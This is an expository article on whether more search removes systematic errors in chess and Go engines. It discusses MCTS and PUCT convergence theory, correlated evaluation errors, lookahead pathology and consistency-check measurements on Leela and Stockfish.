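# Whether more search removes inconsistencies in game engines

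## Search budgets and inconsistencies in game engines

A game engine is a program that evaluates positions in a board game and chooses moves. The strongest engines for chess and for Go, a game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups, have two parts. An evaluation function estimates which player stands better in a position. A search plays out possible continuations and applies the evaluation function to the resulting positions. The evaluation function doesn't change after training, but the search can be as large as time and hardware allow. An engine's search budget is the amount of search it may do for one move, and a larger budget generally makes it play better.

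Engines far stronger than any human still make mistakes. Some are scattered, like noise in a measurement, while others recur across a whole class of positions. It is much less clear that more search helps with these systematic errors, because search relies on the evaluation that contains them. The evidence comes mainly from three open-source engines: Leela Chess Zero (Lc0, or Leela) and Stockfish in chess, and KataGo in Go. Leela and KataGo follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned its games by playing against itself. Stockfish belongs to an older line of chess programs that search differently.

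### How an AlphaZero-style engine picks a move

Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* describes the evaluation as a neural network with two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move an estimated probability of being the one to play. The value estimates the game's result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network learns both from self-play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) explains that KataGo's training pushes the policy towards the moves that a search prefers, and the value towards the results of the finished games.

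The engine could simply play the move with the highest policy. Instead it runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of positions one node at a time. Each node is a position and each branch a legal move. One cycle goes as follows:

1. Select. From the position on the board, the engine walks down the tree, at each node taking the move with the highest score, until it arrives at a position that the tree does not yet contain.
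2. Expand. It adds this position to the tree.
3. Evaluate. The network computes a policy and a value for the new position. If the game is already over there, the engine uses the actual result.
4. Back up. The engine carries the value back up the path and updates the average at every node on the way. What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the value changes sign at each turn.

When the search budget runs out, Leela plays the move with the most visits, while KataGo picks a move at random, with heavily visited moves more likely.

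The score in the selection step comes from a rule with the name PUCT. For each move from a node, the engine computes

$$\text{score} = Q + c_{\text{puct}} \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value the search has found below the move, $P$ is the policy's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of visits to the move, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of visits to the node from which the move is played. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the weight of exploration. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves with a high policy probability, and it shrinks as the search visits them more.

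A small calculation shows how strongly the policy affects the search. Suppose $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 2, one move has $P = 0.7$ and a steady $Q$ of 0.20, and another has $P = 0.02$ and no visits yet. Ignore all other moves. The unvisited move has no average value, so the engine has to assume one. If it assumes 0, a draw, the move gets its first visit after roughly 80 visits to the position. If it assumes −1, a loss, the first visit comes after roughly 970. Accounts of AlphaZero differ on this starting value. Lc0's primer gives it as 0, while *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) treats unvisited moves as losses. Leela and KataGo start from the average of the parent position and subtract an amount that grows with the share of the policy already explored.

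AlphaZero also lets the exploration constant rise slowly with the number of visits. *Chess AI* (2021) gives the formula:

$$C = \log\frac{1 + N_{\text{total}} + c_{\text{base}}}{c_{\text{base}}} + c_{\text{init}}$$

*Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* sets $c_{\text{base}}$ to 19,652 and $c_{\text{init}}$ to 2.5, which makes the factor about 2.5 at 400 visits and about 6.4 at a million. A long search therefore explores low-policy moves somewhat more than it would with a fixed constant.

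With a budget of one node, the engine does almost no search and acts on the network's raw outputs. This is the baseline for measuring what search adds. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they studied already plays like a weak professional in this setting. Much of the engine's skill comes from the network, and much of its error may come from there too.

### Principal variation search in Stockfish

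Stockfish uses principal variation search (PVS), a refinement of the classical alpha-beta method. The principal variation is the line of play that the engine currently rates best for both sides. The engine searches the first candidate move fully to get its score. For every other move, it checks only whether the move can beat that score, which takes much less work than finding the exact value. In an example from *Principal Variation* (sankethbk, 2026), move A scores +0.1, so the search of move B only has to determine whether B exceeds +0.1. If B scores −1.3, the engine discards it. If B beats +0.1, the engine searches it again to find its exact score, and B may replace A. According to Stockfish's *General terms*, the engine repeats this process at increasing depth, skips some branches and searches unpromising moves less deeply. At the end of a line, it keeps searching until the position is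 quiet, with no winning tactical move left, before evaluating it.

PVS scores a position by the evaluation at the end of one line, while MCTS averages over everything it has examined. If a move has an average of 0.20 after 79 visits and MCTS then finds a reply that wins outright for the opponent, the new value of −1 lowers the average only to 0.185. MCTS has to visit the winning reply many more times before those visits dominate the average, whereas PVS changes the score as soon as it proves a refutation. In practice, both methods depend on the evaluation at the ends of their lines, and both examine some moves far more closely than others.

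### What one node costs

Engine developers count search in nodes or visits, and the units are not interchangeable. A Leela node or a KataGo visit stands for roughly one pass through a large neural network. The computation per pass varies even within KataGo. Wang and colleagues measured about 33 billion arithmetic operations per pass for the large network they attacked and 0.7 billion for the smallest KataGo network in their comparison. A Stockfish node takes far less computation. Stockfish's small network, known as NNUE, updates its largest layer incrementally from one position to the next, which lets the engine search several million nodes per second, according to SPEC's processor benchmark description, *706.stockfish_r*. *What engines calculate*, from the chess software company ChessBase, calls nodes with little evaluation "thin" and nodes with a lot "thick". Programmers also do not all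 count nodes in the same way.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tuned the engines to equal playing strength to compare them fairly. Over matches of at least 1,000 games, Stockfish with its neural network needed about 81,000 nodes to match Leela at 400. With the older evaluation, which human experts wrote by hand and the developers removed in 2023, it needed about 4.1 million, though a later passage of the paper gives 1.4 million. These figures equate playing strength in one experiment and do not show how many nodes would make the engines equally reliable.

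KataGo's visit counts also include search left over from the previous turn. In an example from *gtp_example.cfg*, KataGo's sample configuration file, 50 nodes of the old tree still apply after the opponent's reply, so a limit of 200 visits leaves room for 150 new ones. KataGo also stores network outputs and reuses them when different move orders lead to the same position. The same number of visits does not guarantee the same strength, since Wang and colleagues note that spreading a fixed number over more parallel search threads tends to weaken play. Within one engine at fixed settings, though, ten times the visits is a meaningful increase in search, and the discussion below relies mostly on comparisons of that kind.

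### Evaluations and consistency checks

Leela's evaluation of a position, like its network's value, ranges from −1 to 1. It estimates the expected result for the player to move, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. This equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. If Leela gives the player a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing, the evaluation is 0.3. An evaluation of 0 can mean a certain draw or a volatile position in which both players are equally likely to win. The largest possible gap between two evaluations is 2, from certain loss to certain win.

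Stockfish reports its evaluations in hundredths of a pawn, so Fluri and colleagues converted them into probabilities of winning, drawing and losing, and then into Leela's scale of −1 to 1. The two engines' scores are still not fully comparable, because Leela outputs exactly 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, while Stockfish does so whenever its estimated chance of winning or losing is high enough. The same gap between two evaluations can therefore mean different things in the two engines.

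No human can say whether 0.3 is the right evaluation of a difficult position, since the engine is the better player. Fluri and colleagues get round this by comparing answers with one another. Let $f$ be the engine, let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be positions, and let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the true answers, which nobody needs to know. A consistency check consists of two relations that a person can verify, $P$ for positions and $Q$ for answers, such that

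$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies Q(y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

The engine fails the check if $P$ holds for the positions but $Q$ does not hold for its answers $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$. If all the answers were true, $Q$ would hold, so at least one of them must be wrong, although the check does not show which.

In one chess position, White has a king on g1 and a rook on d1, Black has a king on g8 and a knight on f6, and it is White's move. Flipping the board from top to bottom, swapping the colours and giving Black the move produces a position in which Black has a king on g8 and a rook on d8, and White has a king on g1 and a knight on f3. The player to move faces the same problem in both positions. Here $P$ is the statement that one position is the mirror image of the other, and $Q$ is the statement that the two have equal value. An engine that evaluates the original at 0.10 and the mirror image at 0.40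 fails this check. Other checks use other relations, such as the fact that playing the only legal move cannot change the expected result.

The true value of a chess position under perfect play can only be −1, 0 or 1. An answer such as 0.10 expresses uncertainty, and a tiny gap between two such answers means little. Fluri and colleagues count failures at several gap thresholds, from 0.05 to 1. They also ran the engines in a deterministic setting, because randomness in the search can produce inconsistencies by chance. Some engines have part of a symmetry built in. KataGo, for example, averages the policy for the current position over rotated and reflected copies of the board.

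### Inconsistency, error and exploitability

Passing a consistency check is weak evidence that an engine evaluates positions accurately. An engine that answered 0 for every position would pass every mirror test but couldn't distinguish good positions from bad ones. An engine can also misjudge a position and its mirror image by the same amount. It therefore matters which quantity an experiment measures, and the literature contains three that are easy to confuse.

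The inconsistency rate is the share of sampled positions on which an engine fails a check by more than some threshold. The same engine can have different rates on positions from master games and on randomly generated positions, and an even higher rate on positions found by deliberately looking for failures.

The error rate is the share of positions in which the engine picks a wrong move, one that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Measuring it requires positions where correct play is known. The error rate can be higher or lower than the inconsistency rate, because the engine's choice depends on how it ranks the moves, not on the exact values it gives them. An engine that rates a won position at 0.70 and its mirror image at 0.95 is inconsistent, but it may still find the winning move in both.

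Wang and colleagues define an engine's exploitability as how much better the best possible opponent would do against it than under perfect play by both sides. Nobody can compute this for Go, which has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, so researchers train an adversary, a program meant only to beat one particular engine, the victim. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the adversary plays by the ordinary rules and can run the victim's network on any position, but it has no direct access to the network's weights. The adversary's win rate gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the victim is robust, since longer training might have found a weakness.

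An adversary steers the game towards the positions that the victim handles worst, however rare they are in normal play. An engine can therefore become more consistent on randomly sampled positions without becoming harder for an adversary to beat. Suppose, as an invented example, that an engine contradicts itself on 1% of sampled positions because of scattered noise and on a further 0.001% because of a single blind spot. If a larger search budget cuts the noise tenfold but leaves the blind spot unchanged, the inconsistency rate falls from 1.001% to 0.101%, and the error rate probably falls too. An adversary that can reach the blind spot in every game still wins as often as before. Conversely, a patch against one known attack may completely stop the adversary that uses it but hardly change the rates on sampled positions.

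Self-play removes some blind spots during training, and Wang and colleagues expect it to catch those that are easy to find. The remaining ones may lie in positions that strong players seldom reach, such as those with the large ring-shaped groups used in the best-known attack on KataGo. More search during play leaves the network unchanged but can correct its initial evaluation by looking further ahead. Wang and colleagues liken this to methods by which other AI systems simulate alternatives at inference time, that is, while in use. Whether it works for systematic errors has to be assessed separately for each measure: how fast inconsistencies and wrong moves become rarer as the search budget grows, and whether a trained adversary stops winning at any practical budget.

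## What theory predicts when search grows

Chess and Go have exact rules, and every game ends. A program that could follow every continuation to its end would need no evaluation function. It would mark each final position as a win, a draw or a loss and then work backwards. A position is a win if some move leads to a loss for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. With enough search, an engine would therefore make no errors, systematic or scattered. No computer comes near this for chess or Go, so the practical question is how a search that is far from complete handles the errors of its evaluation function.

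### Convergence on the best move

MCTS skips most continuations but can still arrive at the right answer in the limit. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced a version with the name UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees). It treats each position in the tree as a row of slot machines, one per move, whose average payouts the player doesn't know. At each position the search takes the move with the highest value of

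$$\bar{X} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $\bar{X}$ is the average result below the move, $N$ is the number of visits to the position, $n$ is the number of visits to the move, and $C$ is a constant. If the search neglects a move, $n$ stands still while $\ln N$ grows, so the bonus rises until the search tries the move again. No move stays out of the search forever.

Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem covers problems with a fixed number of steps, a finite choice of moves, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a single best move. As the number of simulated games $n$ grows, the error in the estimated value shrinks in proportion to $\log(n)/n$, and the probability of choosing a wrong move falls to zero at a polynomial rate. Kocsis and Szepesvári also ran UCT on random game trees in which each move has a number and the sign of the sum over the moves played decides the winner. With $B$ moves per position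 and a depth of $D$, UCT needed on the order of $B^{D/2}$ simulations, about as many as alpha-beta search. With two moves per position and a depth of 20, this is about a thousand simulations in a tree with about a million endings.

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) point out a gap in the proof in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. The proof relies on an independence condition that fails inside a tree, where the results below a move depend on what the search did there earlier. They prove convergence for a different bonus, proportional to $N^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, used a similar form, $N^{1/2}/n$, which the theorem doesn't exactly cover.

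A rough calculation for PUCT, the rule in Leela and KataGo, leads to the same conclusion. A move with policy $p$ that stays worse than the best move by a gap $g$ gets about $c\,p\sqrt{N}/g$ of $N$ visits, where $c$ is the exploration constant. With $c = 1.5$, $p = 0.1$ and $g = 0.2$, it gets about 75 visits out of 10,000 and 750 out of a million. The bad move's share of the average shrinks towards zero, and every move with a policy above zero is eventually searched, though this can happen very late.

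### Refutations with a low policy

Suppose an engine is considering a losing move, and the opponent's winning reply has a policy of only $p$. The search prefers another reply, which looks better by $g$. The winning reply has no visits, so its exploration bonus is $c\,p\sqrt{N}$, with $N$ the number of visits to the position after the losing move. The search first tries it when the bonus exceeds the gap, which happens at

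$$N \approx \left(\frac{g}{c\,p}\right)^2$$

With $c = 1.5$ and $g = 0.2$, the formula gives about 180 visits for $p = 0.01$ and 18,000 for $p = 0.001$, so a policy ten times lower makes the wait a hundred times longer. The formula leaves out the favoured reply's own exploration bonus. If that reply has a policy of 0.9, including its bonus raises the two figures to about 330 and 19,500, so the formula is a good approximation only for long searches.

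The assumed value of an unvisited move, which programmers call first play urgency, strongly affects these waits. If the engine treats unvisited moves as losses and the favoured reply has a value of 0.2, the gap is 1.2 and the waits become 6,400 and 640,000 visits. *Batch Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes the trade-off. A high assumed value makes the search slow and shallow because it tries every move before going deeper, while with a low one the search reaches the alternatives only after many simulations. The Go program ELF assumes the best average found so far. The gap is then zero, so only the favoured reply's bonus delays the unvisited move, which is first tried after roughly 90 or 900 visits.

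One visit helps only if the network evaluates the resulting position correctly. If the position after the winning reply still looks worse by $g$, the second visit comes after four times as many visits to the parent position as the first, the third after nine times as many and the tenth after a hundred. Czech, Korus and Kersting (2021) report in *Improving AlphaZero Using Monte-Carlo Graph Search* that in practice PUCT often takes an impractical number of simulations to return to the best move when its first evaluations were misleading.

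Combinations need even more search. Suppose a sacrifice has a policy of 0.01 and wins only if a quiet move, also with a policy of 0.01, follows the forced reply. The search has to visit the position before the quiet move about 180 times to try that move once. To send that many visits through a sacrifice that looks worse by 0.2, it needs more than five million visits to the original position. AlphaZero's slowly rising exploration constant would reduce this number, but the number of visits needed still roughly squares with each additional unlikely move.

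Real networks do reject winning moves of this type. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied one of Leela's networks without any search. It read out the move preferences at each internal layer and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the solution but the final policy didn't. Sacrifices occur in 87.3% of these "forgotten puzzles", and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The network's value output is much better, giving a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the policy's preferred move in 97.0% of the puzzles. A search would therefore usually correct the mistake soon after it first visits the solution, so the main obstacle is the waiting time in the formula.

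### Slow convergence in the worst case

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a problem in which the squaring repeats at every step. A player faces a series of decisions, for example 20, each between stopping and going on. Stopping at the first decision earns a reward of 19/20, stopping at the second earns 18/20, and so on. Going on to the end earns 1. Every exploratory step makes the best path look worse, so only the exploration bonus leads the search along it. The number of visits before UCT first collects the full reward is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the number of decisions.

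Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof and extended the result to the selection rule of AlphaZero and Leela. For a chain of $D$ decisions and equal policy on both moves, the number of visits is at least

$$2^{2^{\lfloor D - 1 - 2\log_2(cD)\rfloor}}, \qquad c = c_{\text{puct}}/2$$

With $D = 20$ and $c_{\text{puct}} = 4$, this comes to $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$. (The paper's worked example gives $2^{2048}$, which doesn't follow from its formula.) A program that listed every sequence of 20 decisions would finish after about a million sequences.

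The construction requires an uninformative policy, ties that break the wrong way, and payoffs that fall steadily until the last step. The search must also keep returning to finished lines whose results it has already found. Orseau and Munos note that the bound doesn't apply to an algorithm that never visits a final position twice, although the problem returns in an infinite tree. Two-player games also offer some protection, because a winning strategy has to work against every defence. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, observe that such games contain exponentially many winning endings for both players, which rules out a single good ending hidden among bad ones.

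The chain does establish that convergence in the limit implies nothing about a budget of a thousand or a billion visits. The same algorithm needs about $B^{D/2}$ simulations on one family of trees and more than any computer could ever run on another. In 2012 it was still an open question which family real games resemble. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman wrote in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) that the reasons for UCT's success in Go were not well understood and that attempts to repeat it in chess had failed.

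### Errors that the leaves share

Even a search that examines the right moves depends on its evaluations of the leaves, the positions where its lines end. Averaging many evaluations removes their errors only to the extent that the errors are independent.

Let each of $N$ leaf evaluations have an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average has $N$ terms of size $\sigma^2$ and $N(N-1)$ terms of size $\rho\sigma^2$, all divided by $N^2$:

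$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

Only the second part vanishes as $N$ grows. The table uses the invented values $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.3$, on the scale from −1 to 1. It compares the standard deviation of the average with what independent errors would produce.

| Leaves | Correlation 0.3 | Independent errors |
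|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.166 | 0.030 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.164 | 0.0003 |

Almost all the benefit comes from the first hundred evaluations. Leaves of one tree are likely to share errors because the same network evaluates them and they usually have most of their pieces or stones in common. If the network misjudges a fortress in chess (a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break), it will probably misjudge most of the leaves in which the fortress still stands.

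The calculation leaves out some effects that make search less helpful and others that make it more helpful. MCTS sends more visits to lines that look good for the player to move, so a type of position that the network overrates gets more visits and therefore more weight. But errors at the leaves can become less correlated as the tree deepens and the leaves differ more from one another. A search that reaches the end of the game also replaces an estimate with an exact result.

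Shared errors do the most harm when they affect some moves and not others. An error that raises every leaf by 0.2 changes the evaluation but not the order of the moves. Likewise, a shared error cancels in a mirror test if it is the same in both positions. If the shared errors in the two positions were independent, the gap between the two evaluations would still have a standard deviation of about 0.23 in this example, no matter how large the search budget.

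The convergence theorem of Shah and colleagues has a term with the same shape. If the leaf evaluations are wrong by at most $\varepsilon_0$, then $n$ simulations give a value with an error of at most

$$\delta\,\varepsilon_0 + O(n^{-1/2})$$

where $\delta$ is below 1 and depends on the depth of the tree but not on $n$. More simulations at a fixed depth shrink only the second term. This is an upper bound, so the real error may be smaller, and the theorem concerns problems in which later rewards count for less than earlier ones, unlike chess and Go. Still, it guarantees nothing about the leaf errors that more simulations alone would remove. To get rid of those, the search has to reach positions that the network judges better.

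### Punishment beyond the tree

The consequences of a mistake can also begin only after the last position the search examines. Searching deeper takes much more computation. If every position had 30 legal moves, alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering would need about $30^{D/2}$ leaves to reach depth $D$, so searching ten times as many leaves would extend the search by only 1.4 moves. Engines go much deeper than this because they skip most moves, but they may skip the refutation too.

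Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied how UCT handles punishments only a few moves away. They call the position after a player's move a level-$k$ trap if the opponent can then force a win in $k$ moves. An ordinary full-width search to depth $k+1$ finds every such trap. Among positions from 200 grandmaster games, taken after 47 moves by either side, about 12% offered the player a move into a trap of level 5 or less. They consider shallow traps unlikely in Go, because wins depend on territory across the whole board and one move would hardly end the game abruptly if another would let it last dozens more moves.

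In the experiments, UCT searched as many nodes as the full-width search needed. It recognised level-3 traps but tended to miss deeper ones. In one position with a level-5 trap, UCT valued the losing move at −0.066 and the move it preferred at −0.056, although the correct value of the losing move was −1. UCT might have missed the traps only because it was searching other moves, so the researchers also started it inside the trap, where every simulation passed through the lost position. With ten times as many nodes as the full-width search, it still typically valued traps of level 5 or higher above −0.15. Some level-7 runs found the win after about five times the effort, but several others failed.

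This happened because UCT followed long lines that looked promising without finding that a short one decided the game. In the level-5 case, nearly 70% of its simulations went deeper than level 5, and in the level-7 case, nearly 95% went deeper than level 7, some as far as level 20. Averaging makes this worse, since one winning reply among many harmless ones barely changes the mean.

These tests used plain UCT with no neural network. A policy output that ranks the winning reply near the top, or a value output that rates the position as lost, would remove many of the traps, so the results apply mainly to positions where both outputs fail. Shallow traps are rare in Go, but deeper ones can still mislead the search, because it can take many moves to settle whether the large groups that KataGo misjudges live or die.

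### When deeper search plays worse

In the cases so far, extra search was at worst useless, but in some games searching deeper leads to worse decisions. Beal in 1980, Nau in 1982 and Pearl in 1983 analysed artificial games with this effect, which is known as lookahead pathology. The games were trees whose final results were unrelated to one another, and the search was minimax, which assumes the best move for each side and passes the resulting value up the tree. Nguyen and Ramanujan trace the history of this work.

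Evaluation errors can become more frequent as minimax passes values up the tree. Suppose a lost position has 30 legal moves, all of which lose, and the evaluation function mistakes each resulting position for a win with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. Minimax takes the best of the 30 values, so a single mistake makes the original position look won. The chance of at least one mistake is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96%, so looking one move ahead raises the error rate from 10% to 96% for positions of this type. If all 30 evaluations were right or wrong together, the rate would stay at 10%. Correlation between errors, which makes averaging less effective, therefore limits the growth in error when a search takes the maximum.

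In real games, a position and the one a move later usually have similar prospects. Nguyen and Ramanujan report that Nau in 1983 and Scheucher and Kaindl in 1998 found that correlation among sibling positions is enough to eliminate the pathology in minimax. Nau and colleagues in 2010 identified three conditions that make it worse: many legal moves, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation function with few distinct values. Ordinary chess has many legal moves but mostly lacks the other two conditions. Nau and colleagues did find pathology in certain sub-games of chess and in variants of Kalah, a game of sowing and capturing seeds.

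Nguyen and Ramanujan then asked whether MCTS can also suffer from it. They built random win-or-loss games with a "critical rate" $\gamma$. At each position that the player to move can win, one move keeps the win, and every other move loses it with probability $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$ every move keeps the win, and at $\gamma = 1$ only one does. For each setting they generated 500 games of depth 50 and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 nodes. They drew the evaluations from the distribution of Stockfish's scores for winning and losing chess positions.

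At $\gamma = 1$, more search made UCT's decisions worse for every number of legal moves and every exploration constant tested. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this effect appeared mostly with many legal moves and strong exploration, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ it was almost absent. Alpha-beta search had the same problem, particularly at $\gamma = 0.7$ and above.

They also proved that UCT at $\gamma = 1$ can fail even with perfect evaluations at every node, in this case because of the averaging. A strong exploration bonus makes UCT spread its visits evenly at each level. Their equations imply that, with two legal moves per position, the gap between the good and bad branches' shares of winning positions halves at each level. Ten levels down, the gap is about a thousandth, so a plain average can hardly distinguish the moves. However, the proof requires an exploration constant of at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\log N)}$,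 which is about 330 for a search of only 100 nodes and far larger than any engine uses. The experiments found the effect at much lower constants, so the theorem explains a possible cause but does not show when to expect the effect.

Chess doesn't look safe by their measurements. They used Stockfish 13 at depth 20 and estimated that 40–50% of sampled chess positions have a critical rate above 0.9. This probably overstates the danger, because they counted a move as critical whenever it changed the sign of the evaluation, and a trivial inaccuracy can do that in a level position. The artificial games also differ from chess in important ways. Their critical rate is the same everywhere, while the estimated rates deep in a chess game cluster near 0 and near 1. Each artificial position gets a fresh random evaluation, so neighbouring positions share no errors beyond what their true results explain.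 Plain UCT also has no policy to steer it away from hopeless moves.

Chess engines generally get stronger with more search, so the pathology does not describe their average play. It can still occur in particular kinds of positions, and a deeper search can sometimes pick a worse move even if overall strength rises. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against search budget before relying on MCTS in a new field.

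### Repairs to the search

Neglected moves cause much of the trouble, so one repair is to explore more. Coquelin and Munos proposed an exploration bonus that grows exponentially with the remaining depth. It avoids the extreme delays of the chain problem, but near the root it samples all moves almost evenly for a time exponential in the depth, even when one branch is plainly bad. Their Flat-UCB method gives each position the highest upper bound among its leaves instead of an average. This keeps the total loss finite, but in the worst case the loss grows with the number of leaves. A binary tree has about a million leaves at depth 20 and about $10^{24}$ at depth 80. More exploration can also do harm, since over-exploration makes UCT fail in the results on pathology.

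Czech and colleagues tried more selective changes in CrazyAra, an AlphaZero-style engine for chess and for crazyhouse, a variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. Their search occasionally leaves the best line at a random depth, with each level half as likely as the one above it, and tries an unvisited move. It doesn't pass these results up to earlier positions, so a random bad move can't distort their averages. A similar rule makes the search examine every check near the root early on, even those to which the network gives almost no policy.

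They also added exact solving. When the search reaches checkmate or another known result, it marks that position as proven and works backwards. If the opponent has even one reply that is proven to win, the preceding move is proven to lose, and the search drops it immediately. Plain averaging would need many more visits to do the same. Another change lets different move orders that reach the same position share results.

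At five seconds per move, the changes together gained about 310 Elo points in crazyhouse and 69 in chess. A 69-point advantage means scoring about 60% against the unmodified engine. Random exploration alone contributed roughly 100 points in crazyhouse. Crazyhouse is the more tactical game, so the larger gain there fits the idea that the changes recover neglected moves. But Elo measures average strength, and the experiment didn't test whether any particular class of mistakes disappeared.

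In a more recent attempt, language models designed the search. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evolved algorithm that disturbs overly narrow policies early in the search and limits how far the assumed value of an unvisited move can fall below a reference value. The deduction starts at no more than 0.1 and never exceeds 0.5. According to the paper, these changes help the search escape the network's blind spots. The ratings give that claim little support, because the new algorithm's 508.91 ± 0.67 overlaps with standard PUCT's 508.05 ± 1.12.

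All these repairs improve the choice of which positions to examine, and exact solving also improves the scores of positions near the end of the game. In the middle of a game of Go, nearly every leaf is far from a final result, so the search relies on the network's value estimates, and better exploration only adds more estimates from the same network.

### Which errors survive training

The policy in an engine's network learns to imitate the search used in self-play. When that search corrects an error, the network learns the correction, so the errors that remain after training should disproportionately be ones that the search did not correct. More search of the same kind may therefore correct fewer of them than its effect on scattered errors would suggest.

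Suppose training uses 800 visits per move, with $c = 1.5$ and $g = 0.2$ as before. By the formula for neglected refutations, a move gets a visit only if its policy is above about 0.005. A refutation at 0.001 gets none, so its training target is zero, and learning pushes its policy down further, which makes it harder to find. If its policy falls to 0.0001, the search needed to find it rises from 18,000 visits to 1.8 million. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that visit counts spread over several moves when more than one is reasonable and concentrate when the search is confident. If the search is confident in a wrong move, the network will learn to be confident in it too.

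Self-play has two safeguards: AlphaZero adds random noise to the policy at the root, so that the search occasionally visits neglected moves, and it trains its value estimates on the results of finished games, which don't depend on the search's estimates. But the same players produce those games, and *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes how errors in policy and value affect the searches that produce the next round of training data. It compared AlphaZero-style programs with exact solutions of games such as Chomp, in which players take bites from a rectangular bar and the one who eats the poisoned corner loses. An additional training signal brought the programs substantially closer to perfect play. The paper infers that the usual signal from search is a plausible bottleneck, which is consistent with the selection argument but doesn't establish it.

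There is also evidence against a strict version of this theory. Sandmann and colleagues studied forgotten puzzles, which the network gets wrong although its search gets them right. They found that search would produce a training target with almost all of its weight on the solution. They attribute the network's errors to a learned preference for safe moves, because steering the network away from that preference recovered 71.7% of the solutions. Errors like these survive because the network generalises badly from its training targets, and a modest amount of search during play should remove them.

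*When Search Teaches Style* (2025) tested how much a network learns from guided search by measuring how often programs made a forced defensive move in Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. The experiment added tactical guidance at the root of the search and switched it on or off separately in training and in play. Without guidance during play, programs trained with it made the forced move 26.3% of the time in Gomoku, against 13.8% for programs trained without it. In Go the figures were 33.8% and 0.6%. Switching the guidance back on during play raised the rate to nearly 100% in both games, so the networks had learned only part of what the guided search could do. The guidance was hand-made, though, and extra visits might affect networks differently.

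Trained networks therefore seem to make some errors that their own search would correct easily and others that it wouldn't. If so, the error rate should fall steeply over the first few hundred visits and more slowly once the search budget exceeds the one used in training. A curve of that shape would be weak evidence on its own, because correlated leaf errors produce a similar curve in any network.

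Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by training networks of the same design with 100, 800 and 6,400 visits per move, then comparing their moves with exact solutions at play-time budgets from one visit to a million. If the selection argument is right, the bend in the curve should move to higher budgets as the training budget increases. As a control, they could train a network on human games, without search, until it makes as many errors at one visit as the self-play network. Search should then remove the control's errors faster than the self-play network's. If both networks' errors disappeared at the same rate, the selection argument would be much weaker.

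## Tests on pairs of equivalent positions

In theory, an engine's contradictions could fade quickly with more search, fade slowly, or persist at any search budget a computer could reach. Fluri and colleagues measured how often Leela and Stockfish contradict themselves and repeated some of the tests with larger budgets.

### Four checks on Leela at 400 nodes

A player in check sometimes has only one legal move. Playing it can't change the expected result, so the evaluations before and after the move should agree. The recommended-move check applies the same idea to any position. The engine evaluates the position, plays the move it rates best, and evaluates the new position. An evaluation is meant to estimate the result under best play by both sides, and playing the best move shouldn't change that result. Leela always scores a position from the perspective of the player to move, so in both checks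 the second score should be the negative of the first.

The other two checks use symmetry. Position mirroring flips the board and swaps the colours, and it works for any position. Board transformation requires a position without pawns or castling rights, the only features of chess that depend on the direction of the board. Such a position keeps its value under three rotations and four reflections.

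For the forced-move, recommended-move and mirroring checks, Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 middlegame positions from Caissabase, a database of master games. They avoided openings and endgames because players have studied these heavily and partly solved them. Pawnless positions with many pieces are rare in master games, so for the board-transformation check they generated 200,000 random positions with eight pieces, the same four for each side. They evaluated each position and its seven transformed copies and recorded the largest gap in evaluation. The table gives the share of positions with a gap above each threshold, on the scale from −1 to 1.

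| Check | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 | > 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 19.1% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 0.08% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Forced move | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.02% | <0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

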